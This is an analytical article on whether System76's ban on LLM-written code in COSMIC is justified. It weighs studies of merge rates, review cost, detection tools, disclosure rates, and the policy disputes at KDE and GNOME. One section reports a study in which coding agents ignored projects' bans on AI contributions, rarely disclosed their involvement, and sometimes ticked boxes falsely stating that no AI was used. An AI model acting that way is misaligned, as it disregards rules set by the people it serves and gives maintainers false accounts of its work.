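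System76 moved in steps from disclosure to a ban, and its template asks contributors to confirm that they tested the change. But no public account of the decision mentions that it first tried a compulsory planning step or a cap on newcomers' pull requests. The researchers based their warning on their reading of policy documents and did not measure whether any of these rules saved reviewers time.

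## Does LLM-written code cost reviewers more than it gives?

System76's main reason for the ban is the extra review work, but the company does not appear to have published any counts to support this, and the reports by Linuxiac and OpenNET give none.

COSMIC's public repositories let outsiders see what the project used to accept. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / pop-os / cosmic-player issue stats* covers COSMIC's media player up to about mid-2025. By then, 35 people had sent 82 pull requests, and maintainers had merged 73 (89 percent). Since only nine were unmerged, at least 26 of the 35 people had at least one pull request merged. The average pull request closed after five days and drew 0.28 comments. One of COSMIC's most frequent contributors had a merge rate that was not much higher, with 687 of 742 pull requests merged (93 percent), according to Ecosyste.ms.

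These figures do not show which pull requests used LLMs, and they stop more than a year before the ban, so they cannot confirm Soller's account. But if maintainers "rarely accepted" the newer submissions, that was a big change for a project that had merged nearly everything. The figures also cover only one small application, which may not be typical. The main repository, cosmic-epoch, has too few pull requests for a useful comparison. According to Ecosyste.ms, it had received only five, against 663 issues, because people send code to the component repositories.

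System76 could produce a better estimate from the disclosures that its earlier rule required. It could compare how often maintainers merged first-time contributors' submissions that disclosed LLM use with how often they merged other first-time submissions. The comparison would miss people who hid their LLM use, but it would still be useful.

Soller complained about pull requests that were LLM-written, submitted by newcomers, and, in many cases, unplanned. Any one of these factors could explain the rejections, and research on other projects only partly separates their effects.

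### LLM-written against human-written code

Much of the research uses AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The full set has 932,791 pull requests, according to *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), and a curated set has 33,596 from 2,807 repositories with at least 100 GitHub stars.

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that projects merged 71.48 percent of the pull requests in its curated set. The rate was 82.59 percent for Codex, 65.22 for Cursor, 59.04 for Claude Code, 53.76 for Devin and 43.04 for Copilot. Codex accounts for almost two thirds of the pull requests, and without it the overall rate drops to 51 percent. Projects merged 84 percent of documentation changes and 64 percent of bug fixes.

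*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports a steady merge rate of about 85 percent for human pull requests. The rate for agents is 14 points lower with Codex in the sample and 34 points lower without it, which is a good reason not to rely on either number.

A more basic problem with using these rates to measure cost is that about 61 percent of agent pull requests have no recorded human review, according to earlier work summarised in *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026). Many of these probably come from developers running an agent in their own project. If such a developer merges the result unread, no reviewer has lost any time, and if they discard it, they may just have preferred another attempt. Another study that paper summarises found clear agent failures in only 35.7 percent of rejected pull requests.

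AIDev also has few human pull requests to compare with the AI-written ones. It includes only 6,618, and just 816 of its 116,211 repositories have both kinds, according to *Will It Survive?* (2026).

*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) is a newer study with a much larger comparison group. It collected 349,156 pull requests from January 2025 to May 2026, all involving infrastructure code, which sets up servers and cloud services. It separated pull requests that openly came from an agent from those that a developer or bot submitted but whose commits contained traces of an agent.

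| Kind of pull request | Number | Median lines changed | Merged | Difference from human ones in the same repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace of an agent | 199,343 | 71 | 78.9% | – |
| Traces only in the commits | 27,842 | 302 | 87.4% | 4.0 points lower |
| Openly from an agent | 10,779 | 247 | 76.3% | 10.4 points lower |

(Ordinary automation, such as bots that update dependencies, makes up the rest.)

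The pull requests in the middle row have the highest merge rate overall but do worse than human ones in the same repository, because people use agents this way mostly in projects with high merge rates. Those projects merged 86.2 percent of their human pull requests, compared with 75.6 percent elsewhere. The last column is the fairer comparison because it removes this effect and also adjusts for size, month and configuration tool.

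A gap of 4 to 10 points is real but modest, too small to turn a project that accepts most submissions into one that rarely accepts them. However, desktop code may differ from server configuration. The "human" group also probably includes some undetected LLM-written work, which could hide part of the gap.

Human involvement seems to matter at least as much as the tool. Projects merged 86.6 percent of pull requests when a developer submitted Copilot's commits, and 70.3 percent when Copilot opened the pull request itself. A person checking the work first plausibly explains some of that 16-point gap, but may not explain all of it, because the two groups of pull requests often came from different projects.

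### Newcomers against regulars

Many regular contributors can merge their own pull requests, an advantage that has little to do with the quality of their code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study mainly of performance fixes, compares agent and human pull requests under the same maintainers. Someone other than the author approved 35 percent of the agent pull requests and 53 percent of the human ones. Projects merged 95 percent of the approved agent pull requests and 96 percent of the approved human ones. Without that approval, they merged 12 percent of the agent pull requests and 61 percent of the human ones, which the contributors usually merged themselves.

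The overall merge rates calculated from those figures are about 80 percent for people and 41 percent for agents. More than half of that gap comes from changes that no second person approved. Reporting only the overall rates would make agents' code look much worse than reviewers judged it to be.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) separates contributors by whether they had established ownership of a project's code, and its results go against Soller's experience. Among people without ownership, projects merged 84.8 percent of AI-assisted pull requests and 78.4 percent of human-only ones. Among the top contributors, they merged 73.2 percent of AI-assisted pull requests and 89.7 percent of human-only ones. Outsiders who openly use an agent may choose small, safe fixes or permissive projects, but these numbers are still hard to reconcile with the idea that outsiders' LLM-written pull requests are hopeless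 everywhere.

Inexperienced developers seem to be the more serious problem. In *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding*, Asdaque, Haider and Malik (2026) studied 22,953 pull requests from 1,719 people in the AIDev dataset who used agents. The less experienced people changed 1.47 times as many files as the more experienced group and received 4.52 times as many review comments. Their acceptance rate was 31 percent lower, and their pull requests stayed open 5.16 times as long.

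That sounds a lot like what System76 described. But everyone in the study used an agent, so the study can't show whether the same novices would have caused less work without one. Programming experience is also different from standing in a project, so a programmer of twenty years can still be a first-time contributor to COSMIC.

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that newcomers' success rates have fallen. It used 2023 and 2024 activity in 294 popular repositories to predict what 2025 would have looked like without a surge in AI use, then compared the prediction with what happened. The share of one-time contributors' pull requests that projects merged was 18.18 percent lower than predicted. That is a drop of about 9 percentage points, which implies a fall from roughly half to roughly two fifths. For recurring contributors, the share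 was 3.45 percent lower than predicted.

The increase in volume was smaller than the paper's title suggests. Across all 294 repositories, one-time contributors sent about 25 more pull requests a week than predicted, or one extra per repository every twelve weeks. Recurring contributors sent about 497 more a week, but they aren't all trusted regulars, since a person who sends two bad patches counts as recurring. The researchers did not identify which pull requests used an LLM, and other changes in 2025 could have contributed to the increase.

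### Unplanned against agreed work

No study here compares LLM-written work that a project had agreed to with work that it had not. The nearest evidence comes from pull requests that maintainers called slop. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 established repositories for titles and labels containing terms such as "slop" or "ai spam". They found 1,786 such pull requests in 76 repositories up to the end of July 2026. Two projects, transformers (a library for running AI models) and click (a Python library for command-line programs), account for 42 percent of them.

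Maintainers had merged only 11 of the 1,786. That isn't a merge rate for LLM-written code, since maintainers picked these pull requests out because they disliked them. The reasons they gave are more useful. One pull request could have several:

| Maintainers' reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| None given | 439 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 |
| Changes made no sense | 122 |
| Looked AI-generated | 117 |
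| Added no value | 92 |
| Broke other contribution guidelines | 88 |
| Author's profile | 82 |
| Duplicated another open pull request | 76 |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 |
| Did not fix the problem | 64 |
| Fixed a fault that never occurs, or added an undiscussed feature | 46 |

Two thirds of the pull requests linked to an issue, so somebody had usually reported the problem first. Maintainers seldom complained that nobody had discussed the work. COSMIC may attract more unrequested features than a Python library does, since many desktop users have ideas for the panel. A linked issue also doesn't prove that the project had agreed to the change, because some people took issues that already belonged to another contributor or that the project was still debating.

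The research also can't show how much of COSMIC's review burden would remain under a limit on newcomers' features like the one at Godot.

The table sets out which comparisons each study can make.

| Study | LLM or human | Newcomer or regular | Unplanned or agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrak and colleagues | Largely, within repositories | No | No |
| *Merged, Not Measured* | Partly, under the same maintainers | Only indirectly, through self-merging | No |
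| *On Autopilot?* | Partly | Yes, by code ownership | No |
| Asdaque and colleagues | No, everyone used agents | By experience, not standing in the project | No |
| Afroz and colleagues | No, LLM use unknown | Yes | No |
| Raskin and colleagues | No comparison group | No | Partly, from stated reasons |

### How much work a pull request takes

Merge rates are a poor measure of how long reviews take. In the earlier worked example, the time a ban would save depended heavily on how quickly maintainers could reject bad pull requests.

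Maintainers seem to reject obvious slop quickly. The median unmerged pull request in Raskin and colleagues' collection closed after about six hours and had a single comment. The maintainer presumably spent only a small fraction of that time on it. The average was more than three days, so some pull requests stayed open much longer. The figures would not include slop that maintainers failed to recognise quickly or never labelled.

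Evidence from ordinary reviews suggests that AI-generated code takes slightly more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 278,790 review conversations, people went through 11.8 percent more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. If each round took equally long, nine hours of reviewing would become about ten. That would be annoying, but nowhere near enough to justify a ban on its own. The much larger differences come from comparing developers. For example, less experienced developers received 4.52 times as many comments as more experienced ones.

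### Patches that pass the tests

An agent can run a project's automated tests and fix its code until they pass. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, worked with maintainers to study how much reviewing is left after that. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents try to solve real problems from open-source projects and automated tests score the results. According to The Decoder, four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three widely used Python projects, reviewed 296 AI-written patches.

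METR found that maintainers would have refused roughly half of the LLM-written patches that passed the tests. Maintainers do not always agree about human-written patches either, so METR had them judge some of those too and adjusted the result. On average, the share that maintainers would merge was 24 percentage points below the automated score, according to a summary on daily.dev. Maintainers' reasons for refusing patches included poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failure to do the main job.

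This evidence is unusually relevant because the tasks came from the projects' own problems and the authors' reputations played no part. It is therefore evidence about the code itself, separate from concerns about newcomers and unwanted features. A contributor's statement to COSMIC that "all tests pass" should reassure the maintainer less than it seems to.

But the agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and got only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally receive comments and revise the patch. METR warns against treating the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. A second attempt would probably have made some of the rejected patches acceptable, but they would have needed another review.

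### After merging

Merged code can still take up maintainers' time if it breaks. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for later pull requests that fixed a specific fault in an earlier one within 30 days. Over the same period in 2025, 3.68 percent of 2,012 merged agent pull requests needed such a fix, compared with 2.34 percent of 4,063 human ones. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.39.

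The relative difference is large, but it amounts to only about 13 extra fixes per thousand merges. The same agent that wrote the original change also opened 69.6 percent of the fixes, which limits the extra work in a project whose own developers run agents every day. This would help COSMIC less, because the outside contributor who ran the agent may have left, and a maintainer would have to write or at least request the repair. A 30-day window also misses faults that appear much later, such as a file manager bug that a user first encounters after two years.

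Other measures give mixed results. Rahman and Shihab, cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, found that developers changed agents' code less often than human code, but a larger share of the changes to agents' code were corrections. Barrak and colleagues matched 2,645 pairs of agent and human pull requests from the same repositories and looked for configuration choices likely to waste computing resources. They found such choices in 10.4 percent of the agent pull requests and 10.3 percent of the human ones.

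There is some evidence that code written by agents in 2025 needed more repair, but none that maintaining it was a severe burden once a project had reviewed and accepted it.

### Does an LLM save experienced developers time?

COSMIC's ban also covers experienced contributors, and how much they lose from it depends on how much time an LLM saves them. In its first trial, which used data from February to June 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks done by 16 experienced developers in open-source projects they knew well. It found that AI made them about 20 percent slower, though they believed afterwards that it had made them faster.

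That result is now out of date. METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, and ten developers who returned from the first trial were about 18 percent faster with AI. For 47 new participants, the gain was about 4 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. In February, METR (2026) called the new data unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if they had to work without AI. Those developers may well be the ones AI helps most, so the trial probably understates the gain.

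*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 6 percent speedup overall and a 12 percent speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. METR thought it likely that developers were gaining more by early 2026, but described its evidence for the size of the increase as very weak (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

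These trials measured only the time of the person doing the task, so we can't tell from them whether reviewing became harder for anyone else. Some of METR's participants refused to give up their AI tools even though they were being paid, which may matter more for COSMIC than the percentages. An experienced programmer with the same habits seems unlikely to give up those tools for an unpaid fix to a file manager.

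### Newer models and longer pull requests

Most of the evidence on code quality predates the agents people use in December 2026. These are far more capable than the ones in AIDev or METR's maintainer test, and they probably produce fewer patches that fail to build or don't fix the bug. The gaps in merge rates and later fixes are therefore probably smaller now than when they were measured, at least when an agent works on a well-described task and somebody checks the result.

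Better models have not obviously reduced the number of complaints, though. Raskin and colleagues found 13 flagged pull requests from September 2025 and 335 from July 2026. Part of the rise must come from "slop" catching on as a label, and more people were using agents. But the monthly number levelled off at around 330 by May instead of falling as the models improved.

Code quality has a limited effect on reviewing time. Suppose a maintainer merges half of the pull requests they review. If the code became good enough to merge all of them, the time spent per merged change would halve. Doubling the length of each pull request would cancel that gain, assuming that reading time grows with length. The length and number of submissions can keep growing even after the merge rate reaches its maximum of 100 percent.

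Human pull requests in Barrak and colleagues' data changed a median of 71 lines, and 78.9 percent were merged, so a maintainer would read about 90 lines for each one merged. When a developer submitted an agent's work, the median was 302 lines. Maintainers would read more than three times as much per merge even if they merged every such pull request. These estimates are crude because they rely on medians, and not all LLM-written changes are long. The median pull request in the slop collection added and deleted only 37 lines in total. However, Yang and colleagues describe a 19,000-line pull request that a leading Node.js developer generated with Claude Code. Reading it once at 500 lines an hour would take 38 hours.

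A longer pull request may also contain more useful work, in which case the extra reading is worth it if the project wanted that work.

The number of submissions has also grown. Agent-written infrastructure pull requests went from fewer than 100 a month before May 2025 to 8,057 in May 2026. Human-written ones grew moderately over the study period, so the agents' work mostly added to what people were already sending.

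Rahman and colleagues draw a related distinction between correct changes and reviewable ones. A correct patch can still take a long time to review if nobody explains why the project needs it or how they tested it. In their survey of 239 practitioners with review experience, respondents did not reject pull requests for AI authorship alone. They looked for a limited scope, reasons that made sense for the project, testing beyond the automated checks, a contributor who answers questions, and someone to maintain the code later. A newer model can help with the scope, the reasons and much of the testing, but COSMIC would still need the contributor to answer questions and stay around after the merge.

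## Can a project tell whether a contributor's declaration is true?

It is close to impossible for a maintainer to show that a declaration is true, because finished code doesn't show who typed it. A maintainer can sometimes show that a declaration is false, for instance when a commit still names a coding agent. When Loupe, GNOME's image viewer, banned AI-generated contributions in 2025, someone in the forum thread *Loupe no longer allows generative AI contributions* asked whether this was "an on your honor type rule". They pointed out that an experienced programmer might end up with the same code with or without an LLM.

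### Traces of LLM use

The clearest trace of an agent is the line that some agents add to each commit naming themselves as co-author, but users can often remove it by changing a setting. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent or Human?* that Claude Code lets users replace its line with any text, and that Cursor lets them turn its line off. In Visual Studio Code, a popular editor, the default for crediting Copilot changed in three consecutive releases, so a missing line may not be the contributor's choice. Agents that work online often open pull requests from their own accounts, but *AgenTag* (2026) points out that people also run the same agents locally and submit the results under their own names.

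Agents also read instruction files, such as AGENTS.md, and a careless contributor may submit one along with the fix. But a contributor can delete the file in seconds, and its presence is weaker evidence than a label because somebody may have set up the agent only to answer questions about the code.

Style is less reliable. According to *New Rule Forbids GNOME Shell Extensions Made Using AI-Generated Code*, reviewers of GNOME Shell extensions look for large amounts of unnecessary code, inconsistent style, "imaginary API usage" (calls to functions that don't exist) and comments that serve as LLM prompts. A contributor who rereads the patch can remove most of these, and an agent that compiles its Rust code will find any calls to missing functions. The first two signs also appear in a lot of beginners' code. Polished work used to count in a contributor's favour, but Nelson (2026) writes in *rust-lang/rust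 is adopting an LLM policy* that polish no longer indicates effort and understanding.

Speed can also look suspicious, such as when a contributor submits 600 lines an hour after someone reports a bug, or a newcomer opens pull requests in a dozen projects in one day. But contributors can avoid this suspicion by waiting a little before they submit, and Git lets them set the dates on their own commits.

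Failure to answer review questions is the hardest sign of LLM use to hide, because the contributor must either learn the code or keep passing the questions to an LLM. But it shows a lack of understanding, which doesn't prove LLM use. A nervous beginner may struggle to explain their own code, and a careful person can explain code that an agent wrote. COSMIC's template separately requires contributors to understand the change and respond to review, so a maintainer can close a pull request for failing that requirement without deciding whether an LLM wrote it.

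Horikawa and colleagues describe a dispute that none of these traces settled. The maintainer of open-tv, a media player, closed a pull request as probably AI-generated. It changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, but its commits had no agent label, and the contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion. More than 240 people endorsed the maintainer's comment, but that doesn't establish whether the suspicion was right. If an LLM supplied the completions, even the use the contributor admitted might breach COSMIC's rule as worded.

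### Tests of detection software

Some published results look excellent. *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) describes a competition entry that misclassified 601 of 100,000 code samples and mistook 0.42 percent of the human-written ones for AI. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) reports an F1 score of 97.2 percent for identifying which of five agents had produced a pull request. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms.

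Neither result is strong evidence about COSMIC's case. Ghaleb's task was to distinguish agents from one another, not from people. The competition entry's score comes from a validation set for the same task. *AICD Bench* (2026), a test collection of two million samples, exists largely because such scores poorly predict how detectors handle unfamiliar models, other programming languages or disguised code.

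Horikawa and colleagues ran a test much closer to a maintainer's situation. They removed agents' labels from real commits and ran detectors on 2.7 million commits from repositories absent from the training data. Agents had labelled 5.9 percent of these commits as their own. The best detector found about half of the agents' commits, but only 33 percent of the commits it flagged came from agents, which implies that it flagged about 6 percent of the human commits. Some "human" commits were probably unlabelled agent work, so the detector may have been right more often than these figures suggest.

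The detectors relied mostly on length. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code commit message had 73 words and the median human one had 10. Among commits of similar size, the best detector's score for Claude Code fell from 0.860 to 0.600, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A contributor who writes a short message by hand and splits the change into smaller parts would remove much of the evidence.

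Asking a stronger LLM to judge didn't solve the problem. Given 16 examples, OpenAI's gpt-6-sol caught 79 percent of agent commits in a smaller sample. But if agent commits made up 5.9 percent of the total, as they did in real repositories, only about one in seven of the commits it flagged would have been an agent's.

In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on whole files, setting each to wrongly flag 1 percent of human-written ones. Their best detector caught 48.4 percent of the files that an LLM had written or changed, while the best existing detector caught 36.1 percent. Detectors trained on examples of LLM-written code, including theirs, did much worse when an LLM had only filled gaps in human code, as in many bug fixes. Six detectors without such training caught almost nothing, even when an LLM had written the whole file.

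Light editing makes detection much less reliable. Removing the comments from the files reduced one version's catch rate from 47.1 to 21.4 percent, and a contributor can rewrite comments in a few minutes. The year before, *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (2025) had reported that existing detectors were not robust to renamed variables or adjusted structure. Training a detector on altered examples improved its accuracy considerably, but contributors can try other alterations.

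False alarms were rarer in Xu and colleagues' test. Their detectors wrongly flagged less than 1 percent of 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, when few people had LLM assistants, but the rate for the worst-affected programming language was roughly ten times the overall rate. When used to identify which lines came from an LLM, the software wrongly flagged about 17 percent of human-written lines, so a maintainer can't use highlighted lines to prove that a contributor used an LLM.

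### An invented example

As an invented example, suppose COSMIC receives 100 pull requests and runs a detector that flags 90 percent of the LLM-written ones and wrongly flags 10 percent of the human-written ones.

If 40 of the 100 are LLM-written, the detector correctly flags 36 and wrongly flags 6 of the other 60, so about 86 percent of its flags are correct. If only 10 are LLM-written, it correctly flags 9 and wrongly flags 9 of the other 90, so half of its flags are wrong. The detector is equally accurate in both cases, but the second has more honest contributors who can be wrongly flagged.

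If *s* is the share of pull requests written by LLMs, *c* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of human-written ones it wrongly flags, the share of accusations that are correct is *sc* / (*sc* + (1 − *s*)*f*). The table applies this formula to the invented detector and the two measured ones, assuming their error rates would be the same at COSMIC.

| Detector | Catches | Wrongly flags | Correct accusations if 10 of 100 are LLM-written | If 40 of 100 are |
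|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 90% | 10% | 50% | 86% |
| Best in Horikawa and colleagues | 50% | 6% | 47% | 84% |
| Best in Xu and colleagues | 48% | 1% | 84% | 97% |

The last detector misses half of the LLM-written work, but it rarely flags human work, so an accusation based on it is much less likely to be wrong. It probably performs worse than these figures on small fixes, where the LLM-written part is short.

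A successful ban also makes accusations less reliable. Suppose the declaration deters 30 of the 40 people who would have sent LLM-written code, leaving 10 such pull requests and 60 human-written ones. The hypothetical detector now flags 9 correctly and 6 wrongly, so the share of its flags that are correct drops from 86 to 60 percent.

An honest newcomer faces a one in ten chance of a false flag on each pull request, regardless of what other people submit. After five honest pull requests, the chance of at least one false flag is about 41 percent if the errors are independent. Maintainers can weigh a regular contributor's record against the software's result, but a newcomer has no record and may well give up after an accusation. A flag from software this inaccurate could justify asking a question or looking more closely, but not closing the pull request. Horikawa and colleagues also recommend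 using detectors only to decide which commits to review first.

### How often people disclose, and whether agents obey bans

If software can't reliably detect LLM use, projects depend on contributors to disclose it. For *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, Li, Chase and colleagues (2026) searched pull requests from January to September 2026 for disclosures. All eight established scientific Python projects they examined ask about AI use in their templates, yet the median project had disclosures on only 4.56 percent of its pull requests. Among 11 quantum-computing projects, three of which ask about AI use, the median was 0.43 percent.

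In a survey that the same team analysed, 715 of 917 respondents, or 78 percent, said they used AI for quantum tasks. That share can't be compared directly with disclosure rates, because the survey counted people rather than pull requests and included uses such as reading research papers, which a contributor might reasonably not mention. One person can also distort the disclosure figures. In one project, a single maintainer wrote 1,107 of the 1,145 commits with a disclosure. Much LLM use probably goes undisclosed, but these figures aren't enough to estimate how much.

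Breaches of bans are harder to count, since an undetected one looks like an ordinary contribution. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) instead tested four coding agents. They gave the agents real bug reports in isolated copies of projects, along with each project's rules and pull request template. In 118 valid runs on projects that ban AI contributions, no agent declined the work because of the ban. Where projects required disclosure, the agents truthfully disclosed their involvement in 17 to 40 percent of runs, depending on the agent.

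Agents broke the ban partly because they rarely looked for it. Across all the kinds of rule tested, they opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. But reading the ban made little difference. When the researchers put its exact words in a file that the agents load automatically, three of the four agents still never declined, and GPT-5.5 declined in 3 of 30 runs. Even when the researchers told each agent afterwards that it had broken the ban and asked it to withdraw, the most compliant agent withdrew in only 7 of 30 cases.

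Newer agents may behave differently, and in practice the user might step in before anything reaches the project. The most relevant finding for COSMIC is that some agents ticked a box in the template stating that nobody had used AI. A false declaration may therefore come from a contributor who never read it.

### A declaration without detection

Defenders of bans reasonably reply that a declaration can work even if nobody can check it. Jordan Petridis makes a version of this argument in a personal proposal for a GNOME policy, published in September 2026. The proposal would forbid people to use LLMs to create or modify anything they submit. Petridis says GNOME can't enforce this and that people will still send LLM-generated code. The rule would at least make clear that such careless submissions are unwelcome.

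Petridis sees such policies as a way to shape social norms and does not want them to micromanage how developers work. GNOME needs new volunteers, and Petridis doubts that talented young people will want to spend their free time reviewing chatbot output. A norm can help even if some people break it, as long as most contributors know what the others expect. *Humane post-AI policy for live coding software development* (McLean, 2026) describes a similar policy at Strudel, a program for making music with code. The project declines LLM-generated content but treats contributors' private use of LLMs as their own business.

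Besides relying on norms, Petridis warns in the proposal that GNOME might ask contributors to prove that their code complies, and might ban people who try to get around the rule. It is unclear what would count as proof. Under draft guidelines in the same post, contributors are asked to explain their changes, know the problem they are working on and fix its cause as well as its symptoms. A careful LLM user could do all of that. The guidelines would be better at catching careless work than LLM use. That might suit System76 well enough, since its main complaint is about review work.

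COSMIC's declaration could be useful even if the project cannot detect LLM-generated content. It could deter honest people from submitting such content and give maintainers a quick reason to close a pull request when somebody admits using an LLM or leaves an agent's label in a commit. It could also force an identifiable person who wants to hide LLM use to make a false statement instead of staying silent, much as the Developer Certificate of Origin does with copied code. A maintainer who discovers the lie has good reason to distrust that person's other work.

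The first effect seems the most dependable, at least for people who fill in the form themselves. The third depends on somebody discovering the lie, and it is weaker if an agent ticked the box, because the contributor is still to blame for submitting a form they had not read, but more for carelessness than for deceit.

### How projects enforce bans

Many projects act on suspicion. QEMU, which emulates computer hardware, declines contributions "which are believed to include or derive from AI generated content", according to Open Source Says No, and Fyrox refuses any pull request it suspects of containing such content. Maintainers then don't have to prove anything, but an honest contributor has no obvious way to show that the suspicion is wrong.

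immich, a program for managing photos, asks people not to open LLM-generated pull requests and has automated the closing of those that arrive. A maintainer adds a label, and a script posts a standard explanation and closes the pull request. The automation saves the maintainer from writing a reply, but a person still has to judge whether an LLM wrote the code, with all the uncertainty that involves.

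Hora and colleagues report that maintainers of the testing tool vitest label submissions "maybe automated" if they seem to come entirely from an AI, and that the project closes them after three days unless a real person replies. An honest newcomer can therefore keep a pull request open with one comment. The procedure works well against unattended agents, but not against somebody who pastes in an LLM's answers.

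Other measures do more harm when maintainers are wrong. The maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, keep a public list of people who have submitted bad AI-generated work and block their future contributions. Other projects may use the list, so a mistaken entry could get someone blocked there too.

Enforcement also takes time that the rules are meant to save. Nelson writes that LLM problems in the Rust language's main repository grew until the project had to create dedicated channels and a moderation policy for them. Nelson thinks those channels work against Rust's aims of being transparent and welcoming.

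### Enforcement at COSMIC

Little is known about how System76 enforces its ban. Linuxiac mentions no detection software and no procedure for disputing an accusation. System76 does not appear to have published how many pull requests it has closed under the rule, or whether it has caught anyone making a false declaration. Its maintainers presumably read the code and ask questions, as they did before October.

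The project can easily check only whether the form is there. GitHub normally adds the form when somebody opens a pull request in a browser, but a program that opens one through GitHub's API has to add the text itself. A missing form is therefore a sign of automation, but a weak one, because a person could also have deleted text they found annoying.

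## What bans and disputes over them have done to projects

COSMIC's ban could drive away contributors who use LLMs, attract some who dislike them, or change very little. The rule is only two months old, so most of the evidence comes from individual cases at other projects. Nobody has run the same project with and without a ban, and news sites are more likely to report a public dispute than a rule that people quietly follow. At KDE, GNOME and Node.js, people were arguing about rules that did not yet exist, so those cases are evidence about the effects of disputes more than of bans.

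### KDE's draft guidelines

KDE's developers mostly agreed at first. As Nate Graham (2026) recounts in *KDE and AI, and you, and me*, one of them started a mailing list thread about a flood of AI slop some weeks before the dispute of September 2026. Everyone thought it was a problem, and several wanted an official policy so that they didn't each have to work out their own response. Graham, a KDE developer, drafted guidelines that would let maintainers ignore or close such merge requests (KDE's and GNOME's name for pull requests). The draft went down fairly well. Then somebody asked to move the discussion to a better platform, Graham got busy, and nothing happened for several weeks.

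On 20 September, at KDE's annual conference, Eva Brucherseifer and Jan Mühlig (2026) proposed "a lovable, sovereign, AI-native KDE" in their talk *What would it take?* The desktop would be built around a personal AI model for each user, according to Pixel Magazine's *KDE faz 30 anos e debate-se um desktop nativo de IA* (2026). People online had found the talk in the programme and started objecting before it took place, and Graham heard that the audience was fairly unreceptive too. The speakers had carried out a usability study of KDE in 2003, but Graham says that neither had contributed to the project recently.

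After an equally chilly workshop the next day, Graham posted a second draft. Goodtech's *24 heures pour se calmer !* (2026) dates the draft to 19 September, which doesn't fit Graham's order of events. It also reports that Graham closed the public discussion on 21 September, so the discussion was short whichever order is right.

The draft was milder than COSMIC's rule because it would have allowed some LLM-assisted work. As Goodtech describes it, contributors could not submit "vibe-coded" work that they did not understand, and they could not have a bot write their commit messages. Anything they made with an LLM had to be indistinguishable from an expert's own work.

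People on both sides objected to KDE's draft. Some contributors opposed any rule that legitimised proprietary models, because of the environmental impact of data centres and the use of free software developers' work for training. Experienced engineers said that nobody could prove whether an LLM had suggested a five-line function. Two people whom no KDE contributor knew began fighting about the morality of AI, and one revealed the other's identity. Moderators limited comments to KDE developers and eventually banned both. Another person outside KDE set up a website calling for a ban on LLMs, and Graham recognised only one KDE contributor among its signatories. KDE then removed the draft and hid the discussion. The Register describes the same sequence of warnings, restrictions and removal in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *KDE and GNOME Developers Ponder How to Handle AI-Generated Contributions*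 (2026).

Graham apologised for starting the row, but blamed its outcome mostly on outsiders who disapprove of LLMs, saying they had stopped KDE from restricting LLMs. Graham wrote the draft and so is not a neutral witness, and Goodtech also reports objections from inside the project. None of these accounts mentions a contributor leaving. The known damage is that KDE's maintainers still have no agreed policy to cite when they close a bad merge request.

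The people who signed the website would presumably approve of COSMIC's ban. But almost none of them were known KDE contributors, so their approval would be weak evidence that COSMIC will soon gain contributors.

### GNOME's proposed default

Emmanuele Bassi, one of GNOME's leading developers, had written an AI policy earlier in 2026 for GTK, the toolkit that GNOME programs use to draw their windows and buttons. *Exit Music for a Film* (Bassi, 2026) describes a year of slop merge requests and bug reports, along with security reports whose senders mainly wanted publicity. GNOME's developers argued about LLMs in chat rooms without settling anything.

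On 19 November, Bassi opened a request for comments (RFC) on a GNOME-wide policy that would bar people from using LLMs in public contributions but allow private use. It was a default that any GNOME project could replace with its own policy, so Loupe, the image viewer, could have kept its existing ban, and another project could have allowed LLM-written code. Bassi called the proposal harm reduction, and found it reassuring that it displeased both people who use LLMs and people who would rather not.

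Bassi expected most of the criticism, including from companies that pay for work on GNOME. Bassi read one manager's comment as a thinly veiled threat to withdraw resources, but was more shocked by a comment from Allan Day, the interim executive director of the GNOME Foundation. According to Bassi, Day wrote that nobody should have opened the RFC without first asking the community and especially the advisory board, whose members have invested in GNOME and might move their resources elsewhere. Bassi replied that an RFC is how GNOME consults its community, and that the advisory board only gives advice. Bassi wondered whether Day had been given instructions by an employer that Day and the manager share, but said Day might just have been trying to avoid conflict.

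Then someone on another GNOME channel complained that the RFC had divided the community and had come too early. Bassi, who had watched the community divide for a year, withdrew the proposal and on 27 November announced a break from GNOME. *Эммануэль Басси покидает GNOME* (yorshka, 2026) lists burnout, slop and the failure of the proposal among the reasons. Bassi asked others to take over several components of which he was the main or only developer. One of them, gobject-introspection, lets people write GNOME programs in languages other than C.

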